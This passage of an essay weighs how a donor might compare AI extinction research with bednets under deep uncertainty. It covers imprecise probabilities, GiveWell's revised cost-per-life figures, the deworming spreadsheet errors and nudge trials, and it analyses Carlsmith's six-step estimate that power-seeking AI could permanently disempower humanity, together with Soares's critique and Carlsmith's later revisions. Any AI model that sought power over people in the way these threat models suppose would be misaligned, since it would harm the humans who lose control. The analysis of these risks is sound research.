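One response is to use imprecise probabilities. A person then has a set of probability functions, each compatible with the evidence, and no best guess among them. Ordinary expected-value reasoning gives no single answer in this case, so the person needs another rule. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) examines one called maximality, which permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set.

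Suppose the donor's set contains two probability functions. On the first, extinction research saves a million lives. On the second, it causes 1,000 deaths, perhaps because it speeds up dangerous technology. The nets save 240 lives on both. Under maximality, the donor may fund either the research or the nets, but not treats for sick children. The treats are worth the equivalent of one life on both functions, so the nets are better on both.

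That last verdict depends on ignoring the nets' long-run effects. Mogensen compares nets with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, an American charity that once arranged for a boy who had finished leukaemia treatment to spend a day as Batman's sidekick. He argues that, given how little anyone knows, at least one reasonable probability function will favour the wishes, so an impartial donor who follows maximality need not prefer the nets. He expects that such a donor need not prefer extinction research either, because there is little evidence that it works. This undermines the longtermist claim that the donor ought to fund the research, but the donor is still free to fund it.

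Other rules lead to different conclusions. One permits only options that are best on at least one function. This might rule out the wishes, because if nets are harmful through population growth, family planning may beat both nets and wishes. Another rule selects the option whose worst expected value is highest, which in the two-function example is the nets. Mogensen thinks rationality may allow such pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

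Maximality also has awkward results. Suppose someone's probability for an event ranges from 10% to 80%. One bet wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. A second bet loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees $5, but each bet alone has a negative expected value at some probability in the range, so maximality lets the person refuse the first and then the second.

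One critic replied that, by Mogensen's reasoning, a donor might as well support a charity that spreads malaria, and rejected such wide sets of probabilities for that reason. Mogensen mostly agreed. He is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual priorities are right, but does not know how to defend them without understating the uncertainty.

### Having to choose anyway

People often make decisions under this kind of uncertainty. Greaves notes that choosing a degree, having a child and going to war all involve serious arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Most people decide somewhat arbitrarily and are not paralysed by having to do so. Greaves allows that a rational donor may just have to settle on a probability and act on it. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) treats the problem as one of fragile probabilities, where the donor can have a best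 guess while knowing that it could easily change. This is close to Karnofsky's concern about robustness.

Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, defended numerical probabilities even for unprecedented events in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She argues that people make claims about the future anyway, and that they interpret words such as "unlikely" very differently. Numbers also let people discuss how new evidence should change a view. In her example, someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, this person's estimate of the extinction risk would rise to one in a thousand.

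Those three figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack and a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction if it happens imply a total risk of at least one in 100,000. The error helps Hickman's case, since vaguer words would have hidden it. But numbers can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%.

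Hickman also points out that Metaculus forecasters raised the probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while published commentary was divided. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is impressive, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics and that a good record on AI milestones is evidence about future milestones. The dispute is over whether such skill extends to forecasting extinction. Hickman herself thinks the exact estimates matter less to policymakers than identifying the warning signs.

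Several readers objected that if probability estimates are unreliable, this also weakens the case against intervening. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a judgement about probabilities. One reader imagined reliable news that aliens would arrive in 20 years, with no further details. There would be no reference class and no theory, but hardly anyone would think this a reason to do nothing.

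A donor needs a good deal of confidence to treat the risk as negligible. If the donor gives even a 1% chance to the hypothesis that the risk is 10%, the overall risk is at least 0.1%, the cautious figure that Greaves and MacAskill use. But the donor cannot infer from this how much a given policy or grant would change the risk, and the grant could increase it.

### Acting without a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a wide range of risk levels, including a negligible one. They also want forecasters to explain their reasoning and to focus on AI milestones and economic effects, where they can use outcomes to correct their errors.

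They repeated the argument in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, adding that the effects of each policy are as uncertain as the risk, in both direction and size. They favour resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm, and list measures such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. These seem sensible however likely one thinks extinction is. But they also cautiously support releasing AI models openly, while conceding that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Anyone who accepts that trade-off must think loss of control fairly unlikely, or at least less important than the benefits of open release, so the judgement still relies on a rough probability.

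The same essay calls a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions) a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true level might be zero and that research could clarify it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that this category is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example, the asteroid YR4, suggests that a speculative risk can still have a usable probability. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question.

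Narayanan and Kapoor's position had changed little by 2026. *At a glance* still lists their 2024 essay among their foundational work. In May 2026 they argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than other policies, especially when less restrictive measures are available. That argument depends less on the quality of forecasts than on the difficulty of enforcement. They think limiting access to powerful models would gain a few months at most, because freely available models soon catch up.

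Their position is compatible with the donor's research grant. The 2025 essay calls for more funding for research on AI risks, partly to reduce the uncertainty, and Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats were worth worrying about and that he was glad people were studying them. But even a policy that helps at every level of risk costs money. To choose between the research and the nets, the donor needs at least a rough idea of how much good the research will do.

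## Whether impact estimates fall as they are studied

A donor who has only a rough estimate of how much good a project will do can look at how estimates for similar projects usually change with further study. If first estimates tend to be too high, the donor can lower a new one before anyone has studied the project.

### Predictable drift

Suppose a donor expects a project to save 100 lives. A planned trial will either confirm that it works, which would raise the estimate to 200, or find that it doesn't, which would lower it to 0. An estimate of 100 makes sense only if the donor thinks the two results equally likely. A donor who privately expects the trial to fail four times out of five should already be saying 40. In general, today's expected value must equal the average of the expected values the donor might hold after the study, each weighted by its probability:

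E = p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + … + pₙEₙ.

If someone can predict that a certain kind of estimate will fall as it is studied, the estimate is biased upward, and they can correct it immediately. For example, if such estimates have lost half their value on average, halving the next one removes the expected fall.

The rule is about the average change in an estimate, which can differ from the most common change. A project with one chance in 100 of saving 100,000 lives, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 1,000 lives. Research that settled the matter would cut the estimate to zero 99 times in 100 and raise it a hundredfold the other time. A donor who saw a dozen separate estimates of this kind all fall to zero would have no reason to be surprised, because that would happen about 89% of the time even if all of them had been sound. When success is this unlikely, it takes a great many cases to tell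 whether the estimates were biased or the projects were unlucky.

The estimated cost of saving a life will tend to rise somewhat as an intervention is studied, even when the original estimate of lives saved was unbiased. If $1 million will save either 100 lives or 300, with equal probability, it saves 200 on average, at $5,000 each. Once the donor learns which it is, the cost per life will be either $10,000 or about $3,300, and the average of those is about $6,700.

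### GiveWell's cost per life saved

The best-documented case comes from Sinick, who reviewed GiveWell's figures after working there. When he became interested in philanthropy in 2009, he assumed that a closer look would make a project seem better about as often as worse. He was surprised by how strongly the changes ran in one direction.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Programme | Cost per life saved |
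|---|---|---|---|
| By 2009 | VillageReach | Its own vaccination pilot | Under $200 |
| End of 2009 | GiveWell | The same pilot | $545 |
| End of 2011 | GiveWell | Bednets | $1,600 |
| End of 2012 | GiveWell | Bednets | $2,300 |
| 2022–24 average | GiveWell | Bednets | $5,500 |

The figure in the last row is more recent than Sinick's account and comes from GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*. The other three programmes recommended there cost between $3,500 and $4,500 per life saved.

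The table covers two charities, so its more than 25-fold rise is not the growth of a single estimate. VillageReach, which works to increase vaccination rates, was GiveWell's top charity in 2009 and 2010, and the Against Malaria Foundation then replaced it. Only two of the changes are clearly revisions of a single estimate. GiveWell's figure for the VillageReach pilot was nearly three times the charity's own, and GiveWell's figure for nets rose by 44% in 2012 after Sinick checked the page and found a problem.

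GiveWell had decided by 2011 that the malaria charity was a better choice than VillageReach had ever been. Sinick reasoned from this that VillageReach's true cost per life saved must have been at least as high as that of nets, so its original figure was too low by a factor of ten or more. The argument is weak because GiveWell preferred the nets partly because there was less doubt about them, and a charity can be a safer choice without costing less per life saved.

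The rise since 2012 is also hard to read as the correction of an error. American consumer prices rose by about a third over the period. GiveWell (2021, updated 2025) thinks its top programmes have probably become less cost-effective over time. The average also depends on where the money goes. Two grants for malaria medicine in March 2024 had estimated costs of about $3,500 per life saved in the Nigerian state of Borno and $6,500 in Togo. The Congo nets, at roughly $4,100 per life, are cheaper than the recent average. There is still good evidence that early estimates were too favourable, by a factor of perhaps 1.5 to 3 where the comparison is fair.

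### Many small failures

Sinick thought he had repeatedly made the same mistake. He would find a reason a programme might do less good than expected, decide it was very unlikely to matter, and forget about it, without noticing how many times he had done this.

His list for bednets includes the possibility that another funder would have bought the nets anyway, that the people handing them out would otherwise have provided more valuable health care, that the five trials behind the mortality estimate share a hidden flaw, that reviewers missed unpublished trials with poor results, and that mosquitoes will learn to bite during the day. He thought none of these was a big problem and that nets had stood up to scrutiny unusually well.

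Suppose there are twenty such problems, each with an independent 5% chance of making the programme worthless. The chance that none of them does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Someone who dismissed each one would therefore overestimate the programme's expected value almost threefold. GiveWell's first correction to its estimate for VillageReach happened to be about the same size.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If each problem would only halve the value, 60% of it survives. If the problems all have one common cause and occur together, 95% survives. There may also be ways for a project to do better than expected: twenty independent 5% chances of doubling the value would multiply it by 2.65, almost cancelling the loss. When a reader asked Sinick whether he had looked for such possibilities, he replied that he had made no concerted effort to, but didn't know of any compelling candidates.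 There is some reason to think that the possible failures do outnumber the possible gains, since a plan usually describes what happens if everything works, and departures from it therefore do more harm than good.

Happier Lives Institute's critique, *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers*, combines real objections to the case for nets, leaving out two whose effects were especially unclear. Together, the remaining objections lower the estimated effects by 29%, which is noticeable but much less than the 64% in the stylized example.

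### The deworming spreadsheet

Some estimates fall because somebody made a mistake. In 2011, GiveWell investigated a figure in *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a reference work backed by the World Bank and the World Health Organization. The book put the cost of treating children for soil-transmitted worms at $3.41 per disability-adjusted life-year, which is roughly a year of healthy life. Only one other health measure in the book looked cheaper. *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* reports that GiveWell's staff corresponded with six scholars over several months before obtaining the spreadsheet behind the number. The staff found five errors, and correcting them raised the cost to $326.43.

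Nearly all of the supposed benefit came from preventing mental impairment caused by roundworm. The calculation counted every child at risk of this impairment as having it, which overstated the number of cases twentyfold. It also applied a count meant for a million children to a group of about 209,000, which inflated the number by a further factor of nearly five. An official table had also swapped the severity score for this impairment with the score for a blocked intestine, so the calculation treated the impairment as almost as bad as blindness. Together, these mistakes exaggerated the main benefit nearly 2,000-fold. The overall estimate was off by less, because the errors affected the other benefits less severely.

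A simple comparison with official figures could have exposed the problem. The inputs implied that schoolchildren in Latin America were losing 11.2 million years of healthy life annually to this one impairment, while the official total for every effect of roundworm on those children was 31,000 years. Yet the estimate appeared in a chapter with 18 authors, an article in *The Lancet* cited it, and GiveWell used it.

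Further study also made deworming look better in one respect. The original calculation left out the lasting effects of infection, and including them lowered the corrected cost from $326 to $138. GiveWell's own best estimate was between $30 and $80, which is still about 9 to 23 times the published cost, but someone who had stopped at the first correction would have been too pessimistic.

GiveWell picked this figure from the book partly because it seemed too good, as another study had put the cost at $280. An error in the opposite direction would have lowered deworming's ranking, and fewer people would have cited or checked the estimate. This is the optimizer's curse applied to spreadsheet errors. The case is therefore a poor guide to how wrong a typical estimate is, but a better guide to why an estimate may rank near the top of a list. GiveWell now does its own analysis of each grant it considers,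 a change that GiveWell (2017) attributes to this episode. Its staff also made mistakes when they first tried to correct the figure, missing one of the five errors and introducing new ones.

### Results from elsewhere

A correct estimate from a good trial may still not hold elsewhere. The economist Eva Vivalt collected 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 kinds of development programme, such as school meals, microfinance and bednets, and tested how well the studies of a programme predict the result of another study of the same programme and outcome. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt 2019), a set of slides from a conference talk, reports that in the median case the prediction has the right sign 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The typical error was 2.15 times the size of the average effect. The published figures are slightly worse, at 61% and about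 2.5 times, according to *Generalisability*, a chapter from an online text on trial design.

The effect of bednets on malaria was one of only a few cases in which the prediction would have the right sign at least 90% of the time. For most microfinance outcomes, the prediction was barely better than a coin flip.

A programme whose effects vary widely can do better in the next place as well as worse, but two of Vivalt's results point downwards. Her World Bank blog post *What do 600 papers on 20 types of interventions tell us …?* summarizes an early version of the work. In it, each extra point of predicted effect went with only 0.6 to 0.7 of a point in the study she had left out, even after correcting for noise in the predictions. Programmes that look better than others therefore tend to keep only part of their lead. The published paper, Vivalt (2020), also found smaller effects in programmes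 run by governments than in those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for the size of the study. A donor who pays for a government to copy a charity's successful pilot should therefore expect less than the pilot achieved.

According to the forum post *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show …?*, the economist Rachel Glennerster thinks generalization is much less of a problem than this and doubts Vivalt's way of measuring it. In reply, Vivalt accepted that a good enough theory of why a programme works might explain much of the variation. But she worried that people seldom build one and instead rely on a single study, often one with an unusually large effect. She added that a result from Kenya does not even predict other results from Kenya very well.

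She has also studied how policymakers respond to evidence, with Aidan Coville of the World Bank. In the interview Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Eva Vivalt's research suggests social science findings don't generalize*, she gives the example of officials who expect a programme to raise school enrolment by three percentage points. If a study finds an increase of five points, they accept that figure, but if it finds an increase of one, they only lower their estimate to two. When the two findings are equally likely, the officials' average belief afterwards is 3.5, although the evidence averages 3. Later results will tend to lower the estimates of people who learn this way.

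### Nudges in journals and in government

The clearest measurement of such a fall is for nudges, small changes like a reminder or a simpler letter that are meant to influence what people do without restricting their options or paying them. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials from academic journals with the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that run such trials for government agencies. The units' 126 trials covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the units' trials.

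Most of the gap came from which trials were published. The typical journal trial gave the nudge to 484 people, too few to reliably detect an effect below about six percentage points, while the typical unit trial gave it to about 10,000. A small trial usually reaches statistical significance only if the effect is large or chance exaggerates it, and researchers seldom write up trials that don't reach it. In an earlier draft, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) estimated that trials without a significant result had about a one-in-ten chance of being published. The journal trials large enough to detect small effects found an average effect of around one percentage point, similar to that in the unit trials.

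That draft concluded that selective publication could explain the whole difference. The published version put its share at about 70%, which implies that the journal nudges did work better, with a true average effect of between three and four points. The two sets of trials tested different nudges. For example, academics more often delivered theirs in person, while the units mainly sent letters and emails. The sixfold gap therefore reflects both exaggeration and real differences.

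DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to guess the units' results beforehand. The median guess was 4 points, nearly three times the actual effect of 1.4, but the median among people who worked on nudges in practice was 1.95. This suggests that people may be able to correct a bias in advance if they have seen enough results outside the journals. Even an effect of 1.4 points can be well worth having, because a nudge costs almost nothing to send.

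### GiveWell's lookbacks

In July 2025, GiveWell published its first "lookbacks", reviews of its own grants two or three years on. One covered $17 million for New Incentives, a charity that gives caregivers in northern Nigeria small payments for bringing their children to be vaccinated. GiveWell had originally rated the grant at about 11 times its cost-effectiveness benchmark, but GiveWell (2025) judged it about twice as cost-effective as that. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better*, from June 2026, estimates that the grant saved around 8,000 lives, at half the expected cost per child. The programme remained cost-effective as it grew from about 70,000 children a year to 1.5 million.

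Lookbacks can be wrong too. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* reports that staff found an error in the New Incentives figures twelve days after publication and had to redo them, though the main conclusion still held. The reviewers replace forecasts of cost and coverage with actual figures, but they still use a model to estimate how many deaths the programme averted. A separate internal review found that the effect on vaccination after the payments stop was missing from the model. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* now puts the resulting loss at 10–30% of cost-effectiveness in states new to the programme.

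GiveWell's view of vitamin A supplements has been less stable. Its December 2024 grant report, *Helen Keller Intl*, mentions "significant swings" in the estimates over three years. After re-examining the evidence, GiveWell now thinks the supplements lower a child's risk of death by between 1% and 11%. GiveWell (2026) still rates its latest grant at 25 times the benchmark, because more detailed local analysis lets it send the money where the supplements should help most. Study can therefore benefit a donor who can choose where the money goes, even when it lowers the estimate for the average place.

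If an evaluator had already discounted its estimates by roughly the right amount, we would expect later revisions in both directions. A few cases cannot establish that GiveWell has done this, especially when it is reviewing itself, and its staff admit in GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better Webinar Transcript* (2026) that they have not always done such reviews as well as they should. Still, estimates do not always decline steadily in the way Sinick described.

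### Projects nobody has measured

None of these falls would change the choice between extinction research and bednets. On the smallest population estimate, the research starts at about 4,000 times the value of bednets. If its value shrank as much as the nudges' did, the ratio would still be more than 600, and if it shrank a hundredfold, as the deworming estimate did at its worst, the ratio would be 40. On Sinick's reasoning, it would take about 160 independent 5% chances of total failure to remove the lead.

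Estimates that rest on no measurements would probably fall further. Among the nudges, the exaggeration was concentrated in the noisiest trials, and a guess about what share of AI catastrophes $1 billion would prevent is noisier than any trial. Selection may also inflate published estimates, because people who calculate that an obscure danger isn't worth funding have little reason to publish the result. Most importantly, GiveWell could catch the deworming error by comparing the spreadsheet with official disease totals. No official total exists for prevented catastrophes, so an error of the same size could remain in the estimate indefinitely.

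Early estimates could also be too low. One reader told Sinick that he now thought a dollar did far more good than he once believed, because his early estimates had ignored the effects on later generations. A supporter of the research might add that Greaves and MacAskill deliberately chose cautious inputs, so a further discount would count the same doubts twice. That is possible, but GiveWell also called its $545 figure for VillageReach "conservative".

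Karnofsky's response to rough estimates was to check a charity's story from as many angles as possible. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, he extends his model, in which a claim of X has an error as large as X, to the case where K independent checks all support the claim. With the same prior as before, the adjusted value becomes

KX/(X² + K).

For a claim of 10, going from one check to 25 raises the adjusted value from about 0.1 to 2. The raw estimate stays at 10, while a donor who discounted it properly at the start grows steadily more optimistic. A bigger claim cannot replace these checks, because with K checks the adjusted value can never exceed half the square root of K.

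Carl Shulman objected in the comments that a prior this narrow leads to an absurd conclusion. If people have a long future ahead of them, the search for dangerous asteroids was immensely valuable for its cost. But the prior makes such value almost impossible for any charity, so anyone who holds it should conclude that humanity has no long future, without examining any evidence about the dangers it faces. Karnofsky gave up the normal prior for lives saved but, as in his reply to Ord, stood by a lognormal one.

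Shulman also pointed to smallpox vaccination and the crop research behind the Green Revolution, both of which did vastly more good than ordinary aid. A funder who had judged either by the usual results of charitable projects would have badly undervalued it. But Shulman chose both examples with hindsight. To know whether bold estimates are usually too low or too high, one would also need a list of the projects that promised as much and failed.

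## Long arguments about existential risk and how they have been revised

Several people have written long arguments about the risk from AI, put a number on each step, and later publicly changed their minds. Their revisions are the nearest thing to a follow-up study, because no trial will ever test the donor's estimate for extinction research.

One of the fullest arguments is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimates how likely people are to permanently lose control of AI by 2070. He considers systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. He gives each of his six premises a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

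| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
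| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for doubt at each step. Collections of specialized programs might do the work without any of them planning strategically. Developers might remove most power-seeking tendencies by training hard against the ones they can observe. A trillion-dollar disaster would cost about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas, so people would still have time to respond.

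Small errors in the same direction have a large effect on the product. Raising all six figures by ten points (with the last capped at 100%) gives 12.7%, and lowering them all by ten points gives 1.6%. Hardly anyone can tell whether their confidence in a premise of this kind is 40% or 50%, and someone who is slightly too pessimistic about one premise may well be too pessimistic about the others. Carlsmith found that his answer ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high guesses for each premise. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

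A 40-fold range is wide, but much narrower than the donor's 4,000-fold gap between research and bednets. Its low end is still ten times the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill used. However, Carlsmith deliberately does not address what anyone could do about the risk, so his numbers do not help estimate what share of it $1 billion would remove.

Carlsmith also tried to allow for the outside view. He has a sense that detailed visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways that the people discussing them never considered. And most of the people he talks to about AI risk are friends and colleagues who chose their work because the risk worries them. He says he incorporated both doubts "hazily", so a reader who applied a further discount for them would be at least partly double-counting them.

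### Too many steps

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was far too low. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, partly blamed the division of the argument into steps. He argued that people who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities. If they give each of six steps about a 50% chance, they end up near 1.6%, whatever the subject. With three steps, they end up near 12.5%.

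Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for underestimating an event's probability by splitting it into many stages and multiplying the estimates for each. In the standard example, from 2015, Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him an even chance at each stage, which put his overall chance at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

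Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose a drawer is equally likely to contain ten working batteries or ten dead ones. The chance that all ten work is one half. Someone who gave each battery a 50% chance and multiplied would get about one in 1,000, because they ignored the fact that if the first battery works, the rest do too. Trump's hurdles were somewhat similar. If he was an unusually effective campaigner, as Carlsmith suggests in his reply to Soares, that would have helped him clear all of them.

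Slight underconfidence in each step also makes the conclusion of a long argument seem much less likely than it should. If each of ten steps deserves a probability of 99%, the conclusion deserves about 90%. Someone who assigns each step 95% because it sounds more sensible will arrive at about 60%, and someone who assigns each step 90% will arrive at about 35%.

The fallacy also includes overlooking ways around a step, as the sceptic about the moon landing did. Carlsmith acknowledges that his premises have this problem too. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. He therefore regards the product of his probabilities as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two. He doubts that the routes he left out account for more than half of the total risk.

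Soares also pointed out that the answer depends on whether disaster or survival is treated as requiring every step. He wrote a reversed version of the argument, in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and AI researchers take it seriously and competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions look no less moderate than Carlsmith's, and they imply a 77.5% chance of disaster. Carlsmith answered that survival surely doesn't require all three, since a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, for instance. Soares had made the same objection to Carlsmith's argument, and it is fair in both cases.

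It is also easy to make the opposite mistake and overestimate the probability of an outcome when an argument lists alternative routes to it, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. If six independent routes to catastrophe each have a 2% chance, the total chance is about 11%. Someone who gives each route 10%, because 2% seems dismissive, gets 47%.

The number of premises explains less of this dispute than Soares supposed. His own estimate of the risk was 77% with three premises and 69% with six. Carlsmith got about 5% either way, though he had adjusted his figures to be consistent. Most of the gap comes from disagreements about the world. Soares thinks an AI capable of a trillion dollars of damage would probably be capable of killing everyone, so there would be no useful warning. He also thinks people would waste a warning if they got one, as he thinks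 they did with COVID-19. Carlsmith thinks that an AI that killed 50 million people would provoke research bans and perhaps threats of war. But he agreed that damage and disempowerment might be more closely linked than his numbers implied, and was considering raising his probability of disempowerment.

### Uncertain probabilities

Carlsmith gave one number for each premise, although he was plainly unsure of all of them. Alex Bates tried to account for this kind of uncertainty in 2022, when the Future Fund, a grantmaker, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. He gathered other people's probabilities for the steps of a similar argument, then had a computer draw one at random for each step, multiply them, and repeat this many times. The risk was below 1% in about a third of the runs and above 35% in about 8%.

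Bates summarized these results with the geometric mean of the odds, which put the risk at about 1.6%. Critics argued that he should have used the ordinary average, which was 9.65%. If the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 19.9%, the ordinary average is 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 1.6%. Out of 1,000 civilizations in this position, about 100 would meet with disaster, rather than the 16 implied by the geometric mean.

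The critics are right that a donor should use the mean, for the same reason that a forecaster torn between several probabilities should report their mean. If uncertainties about the steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the average probabilities, so drawing the probabilities at random changes the spread of the answers but not their average. The geometric mean can be a sensible way to combine several people's guesses about one event, which is partly why Bates preferred it.

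Bates replied that he cared more about the spread than about how to summarize it, which was a stronger argument. If most of the danger lies in a minority of possible worlds, it may be worth finding out which kind of world this is before trying to make it safer. A homeowner who learned that one of the town's two electricians had wired houses badly would first ask which one had wired hers. But this works only if the worlds differ in some fact that people could discover in time. One critic noted that anyone can divide a 10% risk into "safe" and "dangerous" worlds in countless ways, and that the division is useless unless it matches something a project can investigate or has to take as given.

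### Arguments with hidden flaws

All these calculations assume that the argument is sound, but the formula in *Probing the Improbable* does not. In the earlier example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, and there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed. If the risk given a flaw is as high as 1%, the flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. The total risk is then about 10,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from two rough guesses that are not in the report.

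To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues looked at how often scientists make mistakes. Journals had retracted only about six in every 100,000 biomedical papers. One statistical analysis suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received the same scrutiny as the leading ones. Even that range understates how often papers are flawed, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time.

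A 0.1% chance that the argument is flawed would barely affect Carlsmith's result. Ord and colleagues note that correcting for it might change an estimate from 10% to 10.001%. But nobody should be 99.9% sure of a six-step forecast about 2070. With an even chance that the argument is sound, Carlsmith's 5% estimate becomes about 3% if the risk would otherwise be 1%, and about 7.5% if it would otherwise be 10%. Doubting the argument moves the estimate toward whatever the donor would have believed without it, which may be higher or lower. That prior is as hard to justify here as it was in Karnofsky's model.

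### Carlsmith's second estimate

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to his report saying that his estimate of the chance of catastrophe had risen from 5% to above 10%. He explained why in a 2023 essay. He had originally given a 65% chance that powerful, strategic AI would arrive by 2070. Together with the 5% estimate, this implied that if such systems arrived, he would put humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe at 92%. When he imagined actually facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than those odds would suggest.

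He thinks people often don't fully take in what they already believe until they see it up close. Soldiers who know that war is terrible still learn something in the trenches. He had long expected language models to improve, but the models of 2023 still startled him. He suspects he should have allowed for this sooner.

Estimates should not drift predictably, which limits how far anyone should expect theirs to move. A person who puts the risk at 5% can give at most a 50% chance to ever putting it at 10% or more, because otherwise the average of their possible future estimates would be above 5%. More generally, the chance that a probability will grow x-fold can be at most 1/x. A single doubling like Carlsmith's is therefore unremarkable. The rule is much more restrictive for confident sceptics. Someone who puts the risk at one in five million must be 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that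 would raise it to 0.2%. Likewise, people who are nearly certain of doom must be nearly certain that they will never see evidence that would make them much less confident.

A predictable rise in a risk estimate is sometimes reasonable. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign further along the river will say so. The passengers will probably reach that point, see no sign, and raise their estimate to 10%. They are right to expect this, because there is also a 20% chance that they will see the sign and lower their estimate to zero.

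The same is true of Carlsmith's own six premises. If the systems became feasible and nothing else changed, the product of the premises' probabilities would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%, and if the strong incentives to build them appeared too, it would rise to 9.9%. Some critics say that the incentives are already obvious from what companies spend on AI agents. Others put the probability of strong incentives at 90% or 95%, because some rival design might look more competitive by the time such systems are feasible. Either way, anyone who started with Carlsmith's numbers should have expected to grow more worried for a while, even if they had made no mistake.

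Carlsmith reached 10% mainly by consulting his feelings about an imagined future, and those could mislead him. A person with a phobia of flying knows that the plane will seem more dangerous once they are on board, but shouldn't raise their estimate of the danger in advance. Carlsmith says that whether to trust such feelings is a judgement call, and that he tends to trust his future self, who will have more data. The revision makes his beliefs more consistent, which has some value, but it adds very little evidence about AI.

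### Moving dates

Carlsmith's first premise drew partly on forecasting work at Open Philanthropy. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra used "biological anchors", comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that would transform the world. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computation. Her median date was around 2050. Two years later she moved it to around 2040, partly because she had decided that a less capable AI would be enough, one that could automate AI research.

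The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario AI 2027, has revised its dates in both directions. Its original model predicted that AI would outperform the best human programmers by December 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave 2030 as his own median to allow for mistakes in the model that he could not identify, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. A new model at the end of 2025 gave dates several years later than the original. An update in mid-2026 made them slightly earlier, and the group judged that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in its scenario.

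The group changed its method more than its dates. It had extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete, but nobody could say how long those tasks would have to be before AI could replace programmers. It now relies most on how much AI speeds programmers up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimates that AI currently doubles their speed, and thinks that if the factor reached about 20, companies would rather lose all their programmers than their AI. The model's simplest version assumes that the gain above normal speed (the factor minus one) doubles every five months. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. If the current factor were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly the lowest plausible figure, it would take 44 months.

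The group also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him almost the same date, and he became somewhat more confident in it. But he had chosen the inputs to all three himself. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their existing views, and one of them looked at some results before settling on his inputs. The agreement would be much stronger evidence if three groups had chosen the inputs separately.

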